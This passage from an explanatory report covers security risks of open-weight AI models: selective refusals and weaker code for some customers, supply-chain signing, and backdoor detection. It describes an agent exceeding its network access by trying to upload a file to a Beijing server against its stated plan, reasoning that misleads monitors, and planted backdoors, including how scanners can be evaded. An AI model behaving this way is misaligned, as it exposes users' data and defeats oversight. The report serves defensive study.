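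The only American model tested was Claude, which is proprietary. The difference between Claude and the Chinese models could come from Claude being a stronger programmer. The results in the table vary as much among the Chinese models as between the two countries.

#### Refusals and reasoning

Booz Allen also wrote 20 prompts that asked for tools for US agencies and similar users, such as software to detect a Chinese or a Russian hacking group. It says that every Chinese model refused the China version of each task and completed the Russia version. But its own chart shows average refusal rates on the China-related tasks of 2% to 80% across the five models, so none refused every time. Eleven of the prompts were about China and nine about Russia, so two China prompts had no Russian counterpart, including one that asked for an app for Uyghurs abroad to document human rights abuses.

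Selective refusal is still the better supported of Booz Allen's two findings, because it matches CrowdStrike's and because the models' output sometimes includes a reason for refusing. Three of the five models produce written reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek V4-Pro's reasoning for one refusal cited China's ban on Falun Gong. Kimi K2.5 gave similar legal grounds in English, although its code quality did not change for US government users.

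In another case, MiniMax M2.5 recited a rule against helping with military systems and then wrote the missile-tracking software anyway. The code imported six libraries that do not exist and had more flaws than any of the model's other answers to provocative prompts. Semgrep, a widely used code scanner, found those flaws, so in this example at least, an ordinary scan would have caught them.

Booz Allen recommends that the US government ban Chinese models from federal systems and critical infrastructure. It also says it has invested in the tools needed to evaluate foreign models, so a ban with exceptions for tested models would bring it business. That is a reason for someone independent to repeat its tests, which would be easy because anyone can download the Chinese models and the appendix includes most of the coding prompts.

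### Another gap for Qwen3-Coder

Hirundo sells machine unlearning, which means methods for removing particular behavior from a trained model. In October 2026 it reported that 70% of the applications in its test of Qwen3-Coder were vulnerable, compared with 59% in the comparison group. It was later shown that this gap could be removed.

Hirundo counted vulnerable applications and Booz Allen scored the amount of vulnerability, so their figures measure different things. But the 11-point gap is closer to CrowdStrike's eight points than to 130%. A tester would need about 300 applications in each group to detect an 11-point gap reliably.

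The fact that the gap could be removed is weak evidence of where it came from, because further training can suppress unwanted behavior that a model learned by accident and sometimes behavior that was planted. A company that sells removal also has a reason to publish a gap that it can close.

For anyone who uses these models to write software, the 59% matters more than the difference between the groups, because more than half of the applications were vulnerable even in the better group. The code needs a security review whoever the customer is.

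### Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and the server in Beijing

Cohere is a Canadian company that sells its own models to businesses and governments, including versions that run on the customer's premises, and it competes directly with free models such as Alibaba's Qwen. On 26 October 2026 it published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, warning that untrusted open-weight models can leak data even when an organization hosts them itself. The model in the title is Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Fogel and colleagues had used for their BadEngram attack.

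Cohere asked an Alibaba model, running as an agent, to write a rule for detecting malicious file downloads. According to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, the model first examined the machine it was running on, then tried to send a test file containing a short piece of placeholder text to an Alibaba Cloud storage server in Beijing. The request failed because the test environment had no internet connection. Cohere says the request could have reached the server from a developer's laptop.

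#### How often it happens

Cohere reports a rate of fewer than one attempt per 100,000 actions across its tests, and calculates that a service handling ten million agent actions a week could see up to 100 attempts. At that rate, a hospital agent that took 20 actions per discharge letter and wrote 1,000 letters a week would make at most about one attempt every five weeks.

Ordinary testing would probably miss behavior this rare. A pilot of 10,000 actions would have at least a 90% chance of showing no cases, and the hospital would then conclude that the model was clean. The rate also comes from Cohere's own mix of tasks. An agent that mostly reads and writes letters may never do this, while one that runs commands all day might do it more often.

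#### The claim of concealment

The word "secretly" in the headlines comes from a mismatch between the model's written reasoning and its actions. The model wrote that it would not use external tools, then tried to contact an external server. This does not necessarily mean it was hiding its intent, because a model's written reasoning is an unreliable record of what determines its output. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by slipping hints into questions. When the models used a hint to reach their answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. A model can also fail to follow its own plan, as Cohere's example may show.

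The mismatch matters in practice because an organization that monitors an agent by reading its reasoning would have seen a statement that it would stay offline, followed by a network request.

#### Criticism of the method

Cohere tried to find out where the address came from by giving the model the beginning of a network command and letting it write the rest. Some of the addresses it filled in belonged to Alibaba's servers in China. The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server* reports the objection that this steers the model toward the behavior and doesn't measure how often it occurs on its own. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* compares the procedure to autocomplete. A model that has seen thousands of commands containing Alibaba addresses will suggest them.

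The objection is valid for the follow-up test but not for the original upload attempt, which Cohere says happened without any such help. It does weaken a broader claim by Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst. *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting". Cohere's evidence concerns one Qwen model and a very rare event.

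After developers asked for more proof, Cohere published the raw traces (step-by-step records of what the model wrote and did) on Hugging Face, with a script for reproducing the behavior. Cohere was more open than Booz Allen. An initially skeptical researcher went through the traces and concluded that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but found no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor or that the model was deliberately hiding its intent. Cohere says it can't tell whether the behavior was deliberate.

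The story broke outside Alibaba's business hours, and the company was not immediately available for comment. Its explanation would be especially useful because it could search its training records for the address.

### Four explanations

#### Intent

A developer who wanted to plant a backdoor could make one much more effective than the behavior found in these tests. Mada's cheap backdoors responded to every triggered test prompt and to no others, and Alibaba and DeepSeek have far more money and control every stage of training. Yet almost three-quarters of the programs DeepSeek-R1 wrote for the Tibetan customer had no serious flaw. The upload Qwen3.8-Flash-Next attempted contained nothing worth stealing and was addressed to a server easily traced to China.

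A patient attacker might prefer a small effect because it looks like ordinary carelessness. But scattered mistakes are not very useful to an attacker, who would have to find out which programs contain which flaws.

These tests would also miss a well-made backdoor, because the researchers mainly tried the names of political groups and US agencies as triggers. So although the behavior they found doesn't look intended, the studies are weak evidence that the models have no intentional backdoors.

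#### Censorship training that affects other work

Chinese law requires AI models to reflect "Core Socialist Values", as Booz Allen notes, so developers train their models to refuse certain subjects or repeat the official position on them. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had taught its model to write insecure code, and suggested that the insecure code was a side effect of this political training. In early 2025, other researchers had fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models then gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike suggested that the effect may also work in reverse, so that a model trained to treat Falun Gong as bad does worse work for it.

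This theory fits the Tibetan example and perhaps the MiniMax one, where the model started to refuse and then produced poor code. It fits the US government result less well, because a federal agency that wants an administration console is not a censored subject in China. Kimi is also a problem for it, since Kimi refuses the same subjects on the same legal grounds, but its code for US government users was no worse.

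#### Leftovers from training

Developers train agents in thousands of simulated workplaces and reward them for finishing tasks. If many of those simulations saved files to Alibaba's cloud storage, the model would learn to save files there and might continue after training. Ivan Zhang, another co-founder of Cohere, told TechCrunch that his company had seen strange behavior from its own models in training and that it was "really hard to assign intention or motivation".

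This is the most likely explanation for the upload. It accounts for the address, the rarity and the worthless content, but it doesn't explain why code would get worse when the customer changes.

The behavior is unsafe even if its origin is innocent, because on a real server the file might contain a patient's letter. If the model sometimes makes up addresses, outsiders could also exploit that. Cloud companies let customers choose names for their storage areas, so a criminal who noticed which unclaimed names the model tends to invent could register one and wait for files to arrive.

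#### Chance and the wording of the prompt

Small samples can produce gaps that disappear when the test is repeated. Wording can also produce real gaps that have nothing to do with politics. If the prompt describes a console for a federal agency, the model might add audit logs, several levels of access and a records export, and a longer program has more places for a mistake. Booz Allen reports Kimi's result as vulnerability density, which suggests some adjustment for length, but it doesn't say whether the 130% figure is adjusted too.

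A mix of wording and chance seems at least as likely as a political cause to explain Qwen3-Coder's result in the Booz Allen test. Chance is a weaker explanation for DeepSeek-R1's results because CrowdStrike's study was larger, although chance probably inflated the number that CrowdStrike chose to highlight.

### An experiment that could separate them

The explanations predict different things, so a government institute or a university could test them for a modest sum.

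| Explanation | Insecure code | Attempted uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Similar, usable flaws in programs for valuable targets | More attempts when the data is valuable or the network looks real |
| Censorship training | Worse code for censored groups and little change for ordinary US customers | No particular pattern |
| Training leftovers | No difference between customers | A few recurring addresses, whatever the data |
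| Chance or wording | A gap that shrinks with more runs or appears for any government | Attempts mainly when the tester writes the start of the command |

For the code, the researchers would fix the prompts and scoring rules in advance. They would describe six customers at equal length: an American federal agency, a French one, a Brazilian one, a Chinese one, an American restaurant, and a Tibetan charity. Each model would write at least 400 programs for each customer, and the customer's identity would be hidden from the people or tools scoring the programs. If the code for the French and Brazilian agencies were as bad as the code for the American one, that would rule out the political explanations for that gap.

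Researchers could test the censorship explanation on R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the American company Perplexity released in February 2025 after training it further to remove the Chinese government's censorship. If political training caused the worse code for Tibet, the gap should be smaller in R1 1776. A smaller gap wouldn't be conclusive, because the further training could also have weakened a planted backdoor. A cleaner test would train two copies of a raw model, one to refuse Chinese political subjects and the other to refuse something arbitrary, such as requests from gardening clubs. If the second copy then wrote worse code for gardening clubs, that would show that refusal training alone can cause the effect.

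The upload needs a much bigger test because it is so rare. The researchers would run Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a closed network that imitates the internet and record every address it tried to contact. They would vary the files it could access, from placeholder text to invented patient records and documents marked secret, and would never supply part of a command. Detecting a doubling from one to two attempts per 100,000 actions would take about 2.4 million actions under each condition, which is expensive but possible for a small, fast model.

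The same test should be run on American models. If they occasionally tried to upload files to Amazon's or Google's storage, the Beijing address would look like the Chinese case of a problem that models have in general.

### What American restrictions cover

The first American restrictions mostly concerned DeepSeek's app. In early 2025, Texas, New York and Virginia banned it from state government devices, mainly because it sends what users type to servers in China. That concern does not apply to weights that an agency runs on its own machines.

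Booz Allen reports that the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, and some other agencies ban employees and contractors from using Chinese AI models on government systems. The defense authorization act of December 2025 also requires the department to exclude AI from DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer.

In October 2026, the week before Cohere's announcement, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. The order also bans them from acquiring DeepSeek products or any third-party service "developed using DeepSeek", according to the Indian Express.

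On an ordinary reading, DeepSeek's weights are a DeepSeek product, and an agency that keeps them on a server has them on its systems. But Cohere, which sells to governments, published a post asking them to clarify whether restrictions on Chinese AI extend to models running on government computers. Derived models are harder to classify. R1 1776 comes from an American company, but almost everything in it is DeepSeek's work. DeepSeek has also published a version of Meta's Llama that it fine-tuned on R1's answers, so a ban on DeepSeek's products could cover a model pre-trained by an American company. The clause on third-party services might cover a transcription program that contains DeepSeek weights. Read literally, it could also cover any program whose developers used DeepSeek to help write the code, which an agency would have no practical way of checking.

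The order applies to civilian agencies, including the Department of Veterans Affairs and its hospitals, but not to private or state hospitals. It covers only DeepSeek, while three of the four studies above reported problems with an Alibaba model.

### Should organizations screen by country?

Booz Allen argues that the United States should block Chinese models by default from government and critical infrastructure. It compares them to Huawei and ZTE telecom equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and are still paying billions of dollars to remove. It adds that China already keeps American models out of its own government.

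The better argument for such a rule is that testing can't rule out a backdoor, so a buyer has to rely partly on who developed the model and what a government could demand of that developer. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to support the state's intelligence work, and a laboratory in Beijing would find it hard to refuse. US government testers have also found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack with planted instructions than American models, which is a weakness whatever the developer intended.

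Silicon Sands News (2026), a newsletter for technology investors, argued in August that country of origin is a weak way to screen models. It pointed out that no public evidence establishes a hidden backdoor in any named Chinese open-weight model, which remains true after the October findings. It also cited the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, for the point that a locally hosted model does not automatically contact its maker. That is still accurate, but Cohere's report suggests that an agent with network access may occasionally contact the model's maker.

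The newsletter's stronger point is that an organization that accepts any American model could still install a poisoned file or a backdoored adapter from an American supplier. The malicious GGUF models on Hugging Face were dangerous because of who had altered and uploaded them, regardless of where the original weights came from. Silicon Sands News would judge a model by whether the buyer can trust it, what it has permission to do, where its parts came from, and how hard it would be to replace.

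A strict ban on Chinese models would also remove a large share of what is available and require buyers to check whether the remaining models were derived from Chinese ones. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the year to spring 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones, though downloads are a poor measure of actual use. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had more than 100,000 derivatives there. Such a ban would have prevented Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in.

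American suppliers also carry political risk. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models worldwide for 18 days, whereas a downloaded model would have kept running.

The two sides are partly talking about different buyers. Excluding Chinese models is reasonable for a ministry or an intelligence agency, because a foreign government has an obvious motive to attack such a buyer, a single successful attack could be disastrous, and the buyer can afford an alternative. The policy would make just as much sense without the four studies.

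The findings are less relevant to a hospital that wants help with discharge letters, because none of the studies tested medical writing. If the server blocks outbound connections, an attempted upload like the one Cohere saw will fail, as it did in Cohere's test environment. The findings are more relevant to the hospital's programmers. If they use Qwen3-Coder or an American model to build a patient portal, they should assume that the code has security holes and test it before any patient logs in.

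## Checking where a model came from

Judging a model by its developer only makes sense if the files on the server came from that developer. Software companies have checked this for decades with hashes and digital signatures, and free tools now do the same for models. The check takes a technician a few minutes. It reliably detects any change made after the publisher signed the files, but it can't show what the publisher did before signing them.

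### Hashes, a list and a signature

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a whole file. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing one weight out of 70 billion gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, the usual method, nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same hash.

Hugging Face displays the hashes of large files, and comparing a downloaded file's hash with the displayed one catches a damaged download. It doesn't catch a file replaced by an intruder who has taken over the publisher's account, because the site would compute and display a new hash for that file.

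A digital signature solves this problem with a pair of keys. The publisher signs the files with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who has the publisher's hub password but not its private key can replace the files but can't sign them as the publisher.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation, runs a widely supported project for signing models. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced the first full version that April, after a year of work by people from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. It handles models of any format and size. OpenSSF (2025) published the signature format in June of the same year, and the process goes like this:

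1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the settings, tokenizer and chat template.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, called a manifest.
3. It signs the list and saves the list and signature in one small extra file, without changing the model's own files.
4. The recipient's software checks that the signature on the list is valid and belongs to the expected publisher.
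5. It computes the hashes of the downloaded files again and compares them with the list.

If the recipient skipped the fourth step, an attacker could supply an altered model with a new list to match. That step shows only that the list is genuine, so the recipient also needs the fifth to check the model against the list. The README of *model-signing 1.1.1*, a later version of the software, describes both steps.

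Signing the whole list of files also stops an attacker from combining genuine files from different releases, such as new weights with an old, flawed template. Reading the files takes most of the time needed to check a 140-gigabyte model, about five minutes from a drive that reads 500 megabytes a second.

### What the check shows in practice

Suppose a developer publishes a signed model with 70 billion weights as 35 files totaling 140 gigabytes. A hospital might end up with any of the following:

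| What the hospital downloads | Result of the check | What the hospital learns |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's 35 files, unchanged | Passes | These are the files the developer signed |
| The same files with one line added to the chat template | Fails on one file | Someone changed the template after the signing |
| A repackager's 35-gigabyte quantized copy | Fails, because the list doesn't include this file | Only that it isn't the developer's file |
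| The quantized copy with the developer's signature file beside it | The signature on the list is valid, but the files don't match it | The same |
| The quantized copy with the repackager's own signature | Passes under the repackager's name | Who signed the copy, but not what they changed |

A quantized copy fails the developer's check whether it is harmless or backdoored. The hospital could investigate by quantizing the original with the same tool and settings and comparing the results, but then it would have its own quantized file and wouldn't need the repackager's.

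The simplest remedy is therefore to download the developer's original, verify it, and quantize it in-house. The hospital should record which version of the tool it used and sign the finished file with its own key, so that each server can check the signature before loading the model. If an outsider or a careless administrator later replaces the approved file, the check will fail, as long as the signing key isn't stored on the same server. These steps would not detect a backdoor that quantization itself activates.

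Some hospitals lack the disk space or staff for this. Several large developers, including Alibaba and Google, publish their own quantized versions of some models, so a hospital using those doesn't have to trust a separate repackager. A hospital can also rely on a company that vouches for its own copies. For example, NVIDIA signs the open models in its NIM packages, which bundle a model with the software to run it, and audits the code and weights before release. The customer then has to trust NVIDIA's audit as well as the original developer.

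A model fine-tuned on medical text is supposed to differ from the original, but a signature from the fine-tuner at least identifies someone to hold responsible.

### How a recipient knows whose key it is

Anyone can create a key pair and label it with a well-known company's name, so the recipient needs a trustworthy way to confirm that the key belongs to the publisher. A hospital that copies the public key from the model's download page gains little, because an intruder who replaced the model could replace the key too. Josefsson (2026) complained in a January mailing-list discussion, *Best practices for signature verifcation*, that the newer signing tools no longer address this problem. He said PGP, an encryption and signing system from the 1990s, was at least designed to address it, though he conceded that it never solved the problem well.

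OpenSSF's format lets publishers choose how to show that a signing key is theirs. They can post a plain public key on their website, get a certificate (a trusted authority's statement that a key belongs to a certain organization), or use Sigstore, a free signing service that avoids long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends Sigstore as the default. The publisher's employee or training system logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account for just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then records the event in a public log that allows additions but no deletions.

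Sigstore's log is meant to expose an employee who secretly signs a model in the company's name, but it works only if someone at the company monitors it. The recipient also has to tell the checking software which account should have signed the model. Anyone with an email address can get a valid Sigstore signature, so a hospital that accepts any such signature has verified almost nothing about the model's origin.

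According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the signature file contains the certificate and proof of the log entry. An isolated classified network can therefore check the signature without connecting to Sigstore, provided staff have brought in Sigstore's own public keys.

### Look-alike names and abandoned accounts

In July 2023, the French security company Mithril Security showed how easily a name can mislead people about where a model came from. It edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to make the model name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. It then uploaded the edited model, which it called PoisonGPT, to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". The model's accuracy on a standard benchmark differed from the original's by 0.1%, so published scores would not have exposed the edit. Hugging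 Face disabled the copy. Mithril had a commercial reason to publicize the problem, because it was developing a tool for tracing models to their training, but the demonstration was sound.

If the impostor had signed its model, the signature would have been valid for "EleuterAI". Checking the signature would reveal the fake only if the hospital got the expected name from somewhere other than the page it was checking. For a few approved models, staff could look up each developer's official account once, starting from the developer's website, and record it.

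An attacker can also take over a genuine publisher's old account name. A model's address on Hugging Face consists of the account name and the model name, and many programs download models by address. In September 2025, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that when a publisher deleted its account, someone else could register the same name and upload a different model to the old address. When a publisher transferred its models to another account, Hugging Face redirected the old address to the new one, but the redirect stopped working if someone else registered the old name.

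The researchers tried this on models that Google and Microsoft listed in their cloud services. They registered abandoned names, uploaded models containing code they had written, and gained access to the machines that ran the models. They also found thousands of public software projects that referred to model addresses open to this kind of takeover. Google has since begun scanning its catalog daily for models whose original publisher is gone. Keeping a copy of each approved model also protects a hospital from this attack, but its vendors' software may still fetch models by name.

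Signing would stop this attack if the publisher's signing identity were separate from its hub account, such as a login at the company's own domain. The new owner of the account name couldn't then sign models as the old publisher.

OpenSSF has proposed that the hub sign each model as the publisher uploads it, display a "signed" status, and control who may sign for each organization. Signing would then take almost no effort, so far more publishers would probably do it. But a thief with a publisher's hub password could also upload an altered model and get a valid signature. So might a stranger who re-registered an abandoned name, unless the hub retired old names or tied signatures to a permanent account number. An intruder inside the hub itself could do still more damage, and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows that this is a realistic concern. Automatic signing would suit small publishers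 who otherwise wouldn't sign, but large developers should keep their signing separate from the hub.

### Who signs

NVIDIA signs each version of its models in its NGC catalog using the OpenSSF format. It says it is the first major hub to do so. According to Blockchain.News, NVIDIA began signing models in March 2025, a month before the signing software's full release. IBM announced in October 2025 that it had signed its Granite 4.0 models.

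Signing is still far from standard, and there doesn't seem to be a public count of how many major publishers signed their releases in 2026. Hugging Face lets publishers sign individual uploads but doesn't require it. For many of the best-known open-weight models, a hospital can therefore check its copy only against the hashes on the download page. NVIDIA's planned purchase of Hugging Face might change this, since NVIDIA already signs its own models and would control the largest public hub.

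If a model is unsigned, a hospital can download it from the developer's official account, note the exact version, and compare the file hashes with those of the same release on another hub, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, where many Chinese developers also publish. The comparison would reveal changes made by an intruder who had taken over only one of the two accounts. Matching hashes also mean that the hospital has the same files as everyone else, so if researchers find a problem in that release, the hospital will know it is affected.

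### What Microsoft and NVIDIA ask for

Microsoft announced its joint paper with NVIDIA on 16 October 2026. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) describes the paper as a shared classification of risks with matching evaluations and controls. Help Net Security reports that the classification has 30 types of risk in five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias. Anyone can propose changes to it on GitHub.

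To guard against tampering, the paper recommends establishing a model's origin before testing its behavior, by using a signature to confirm that the files match what the publisher released. It argues that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". Checking the origin first also saves work, since a hospital that spent three weeks testing a repackager's copy would have to start again if it later switched to the developer's version.

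When a model has no signature, the paper recommends that organizations record its integrity as an open risk. This is honest and requires a named person to accept the risk, but it doesn't reduce the risk. Because so many models are unsigned, the entry could also become a routine line that nobody reads. It would be more useful if it also listed what the organization did in place of checking a signature, such as comparing hashes from two hubs.

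The paper also recommends that organizations monitor for new variants of a model, changes to the repositories that distribute it, and newly reported vulnerabilities after deployment. At a hospital, one person could check the pages of its four or five approved models each month. Tracking variants is hard for a popular model, which may have thousands, but a hospital that verified its own copy can ignore most of them.

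In December, NVIDIA followed the paper with Model Risk Bench, a free set of tools described in Infosecurity Magazine. The tools measure how models behave and help developers correct weaknesses. They don't identify where a model came from, so they complement signing but can't replace it.

### When the signed model is itself the problem

A valid signature shows that a model's files came from its developer, so a harmful model will still pass the check if the developer was malicious or trained it on poisoned data. Google (2025) said when it announced model signing that users can trust a signed model only if the training infrastructure was trustworthy and nobody had compromised it.

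If Gaperon's developers signed the model, the signature would also cover the triggers they planted in it. If a developer builds on another company's weights, the developer's signature covers the resulting model but not the original weights.

Signing helps with such a problem only after somebody has discovered it by other means. The developer can't claim that the bad release was a forgery, and users can tell from the hashes whether they have it.

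### Published training data

If Alibaba had published the training data for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, anyone could have searched it for the Beijing address from Cohere's test and seen how often it appeared and in what kind of text.

A few developers publish their training data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, releases the training text, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo models. In April 2025 it added a tool that finds passages in the training text that match a model's answer word for word. EleutherAI released much the same material for its earlier Pythia models, and the Swiss institutions behind Apertus publish what others need to reconstruct their training set. The developers of the most popular open-weight models, including Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI, do not publish their training data.

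Since August 2025, European Union law has required developers to publish a summary of the content they used to train general-purpose models, including open-weight ones. The summaries name the main datasets and websites, which is not enough detail to find a planted document.

Even with the complete training data, poisoned documents are hard to find because the defender doesn't know which trigger to search for.

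Training data is much more useful for checking small fine-tuned models, which are also the models hospitals most often get from strangers. A reviewer could read the few thousand examples behind one of Mada's backdoors in a few days and would notice the marker, but might miss a subtle bias toward one manufacturer's drug.

A dishonest publisher could release a clean dataset and train on a different one. If the fine-tune takes little compute, the hospital can avoid relying on the publisher's word by repeating the training itself, using the data it has reviewed and a verified copy of the original model. It would need someone who knows how to run the training.

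### Training records

Repeating the pre-training of a large model is expensive, so researchers have looked for other ways to prove that a model was trained on particular data. Casper and colleagues point to proof-of-training methods, the first of which dates from 2021. In that method, the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals during training and records the data used between them. A checker repeats the training for a few of those intervals and sees whether the resulting weights are close to the next saved copy.

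Recomputed results may not match the training record exactly, because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the result slightly. The checker has to allow small differences, and later researchers used that allowance to forge records.

Newer methods replace the repeated training with a cryptographic proof, which lets an outsider confirm that a model's weights came from particular data without seeing that data. A developer could then prove, for example, that it trained on the same dataset an auditor had examined in confidence. But the proofs are still very slow to produce. A 2024 system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million weights. Large language models have thousands of times as many weights and train for many thousands of steps, so a hospital is unlikely to get such a proof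 for its chat model any time soon.

### Lists of components and the search for a model's ancestors

The software bill of materials (a list of components) that Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend can be extended to models. It would name a model's base model, any adapters, the datasets, and the tools that merged or quantized the model, ideally with a hash for each. Two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, already have fields for this information. OpenSSF plans to add automatic generation of these lists from signed models.

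A list of the models each product is built on would show a hospital that its American medical model started out as Qwen. If researchers found a backdoor in a base model, the hospital could also search its lists for every product built on that model. Hugging Face currently lets uploaders name the base model, but they can leave the field empty or fill it in wrongly.

Outsiders can partly check such claims by comparing the models' weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a fine-tuned model stays much closer to its parent than to unrelated models of the same size. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes this as inferring a model's heritage, and mentions a proposal for a searchable atlas showing which models in the public repositories descend from which.

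Developers can also mark their models so that they can recognize copies later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that some of these marks are a kind of backdoor, in which a secret input triggers a distinctive answer. A defender who found one would have to ask the developer whether it was meant to identify the model.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat these methods with some effort. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares them to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, which is useful even though criminals can wear gloves. It identifies building the methods into the platforms that distribute models as probably the main obstacle to adoption. Until a hub runs such comparisons on every upload, a hospital that wants to know where a model came from has to ask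 the publisher, and get the answer in writing if it is paying for the product.

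## Detecting and removing a backdoor

A hospital can confirm the developer's signature, read the chat template and still install a model with a backdoor. To find the backdoor, it has to examine the weights or the model's behavior. Researchers published several ways to do this in 2026, each of which works on some kinds of trigger and fails on others.

### Why ordinary tests miss it

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. A backdoored model answers them normally unless a question contains the trigger, and an attacker can check in advance that none does. Safety tests, which ask for dangerous instructions and count the refusals, have the same weakness because the model refuses as usual without the trigger. The model that Fogel and colleagues altered for BadEngram even gave slightly fewer harmful answers than the original, so it would have scored better on a safety test.

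Trying possible triggers one by one works only for very short ones. A model's vocabulary often exceeds 32,000 tokens, which allows about a billion different two-token triggers. A server answering 1,000 prompts a second could try them all in 12 days, but it would need about a trillion years for five-token triggers.

Many backdoors have triggers other than a fixed string. *Lethe* (2025) distinguishes backdoors with one trigger, those that need several triggers at once, and those that respond to a topic, writing style or sentence structure. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) adds backdoors whose trigger is split across a conversation and those triggered by fine-tuning the model.

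A date can also be a trigger. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics*, Vaughan describes an agent trained to misuse its tools once the system date reached 2026. It misused them 99.6% of the time from 2026 onward and 0.7% of the time on earlier dates. Testers could have found this backdoor by setting the clock forward, but they would have had to think to do so.

Testing with real requests would probably miss a backdoor triggered by a rare topic, just as a pilot would miss the rare upload attempts that Cohere reported. If the topic did come up once, the tester would see one odd answer that looked like an ordinary mistake.

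### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner that works from the model's files alone, without any knowledge of the trigger or the planted behavior. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that it exploits a side effect of poisoning. Language models memorize parts of their training text, and the backdoored models in their experiments memorized the poisoned examples more strongly than the clean ones. The scanner has four steps:

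1. It draws out memorized text. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue. With no message to answer, the model tends to produce text resembling its fine-tuning examples. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how the model chooses each word.
2. It looks for fragments that recur. It groups outputs that share short runs of characters, keeps the fragments found in at least a third of a group, and joins fragments that overlap. Only the largest group goes on to the next step.
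3. It scores candidate triggers. It cuts the fragments into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts. The ten most suspicious pieces go on to the last step.
4. It tries out those ten. It compares the model's answers with and without each candidate, and raises an alarm if any candidate changes the answers enough.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum of three measurements:

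score = a × (attention from the prompt to the candidate) + b × (randomness of the answer) + c × (likelihood of the normal answer, on a logarithmic scale)

All three are low for a real trigger. The first two are low because the model processes a trigger almost separately from the prompt and its output becomes less random. The third is low because the model's normal answer becomes unlikely. Putting a harmless phrase in front of the same prompt changes all three much less.

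#### What it found

The team planted backdoors in 45 models and added two backdoored models that were already on Hugging Face. The 47 models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, a short fixed marker made the model repeat one hostile sentence. In the other six, mentioning a particular year made the model write insecure code.

| Planted behavior | Model | Backdoored versions | Detected |
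|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed sentence | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed sentence | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 41 of the 47 backdoored models and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. On the Llama models with the fixed sentence, it detected 83%, compared with 77% for an earlier scanner, BAIT, and 42% for ICLScan.

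The scanner can find a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger, because a partial trigger often activates it too. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner's best candidate looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the share of flawed programs.

In the five fixed-sentence models that the scanner missed, the marker either got lost among the fragments or didn't make the top ten. The scanner often listed other memorized text instead, such as the hostile sentence itself. A person reading the list would probably have noticed that, even though the scanner reported no backdoor.

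#### Its limits

The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the backdoor is slightly overstated, because the team used different score weights and a different final check for each behavior. For the fixed sentence, the score emphasized randomness, and the check measured how similar the model's answers to different questions became. For the insecure code, the score emphasized attention, and the check ran a program that looks for security flaws. A hospital could run both versions, but neither is a good test for a model that recommends one manufacturer's drug in otherwise normal letters.

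Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It may miss the secret marks that some developers train into their models to recognize copies. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a larger defense. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inexact versions of its trigger, so the scanner could no longer rely on partial triggers.

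The scanner also depends on the model having memorized poisoned training examples. Lazarus, the attack that edits a handful of dormant neurons, involves no training, so it leaves no such examples in the model. MetaBackdoor's trigger is the length of the input, so there is no trigger phrase for the scanner to extract.

### A trigger that is a topic

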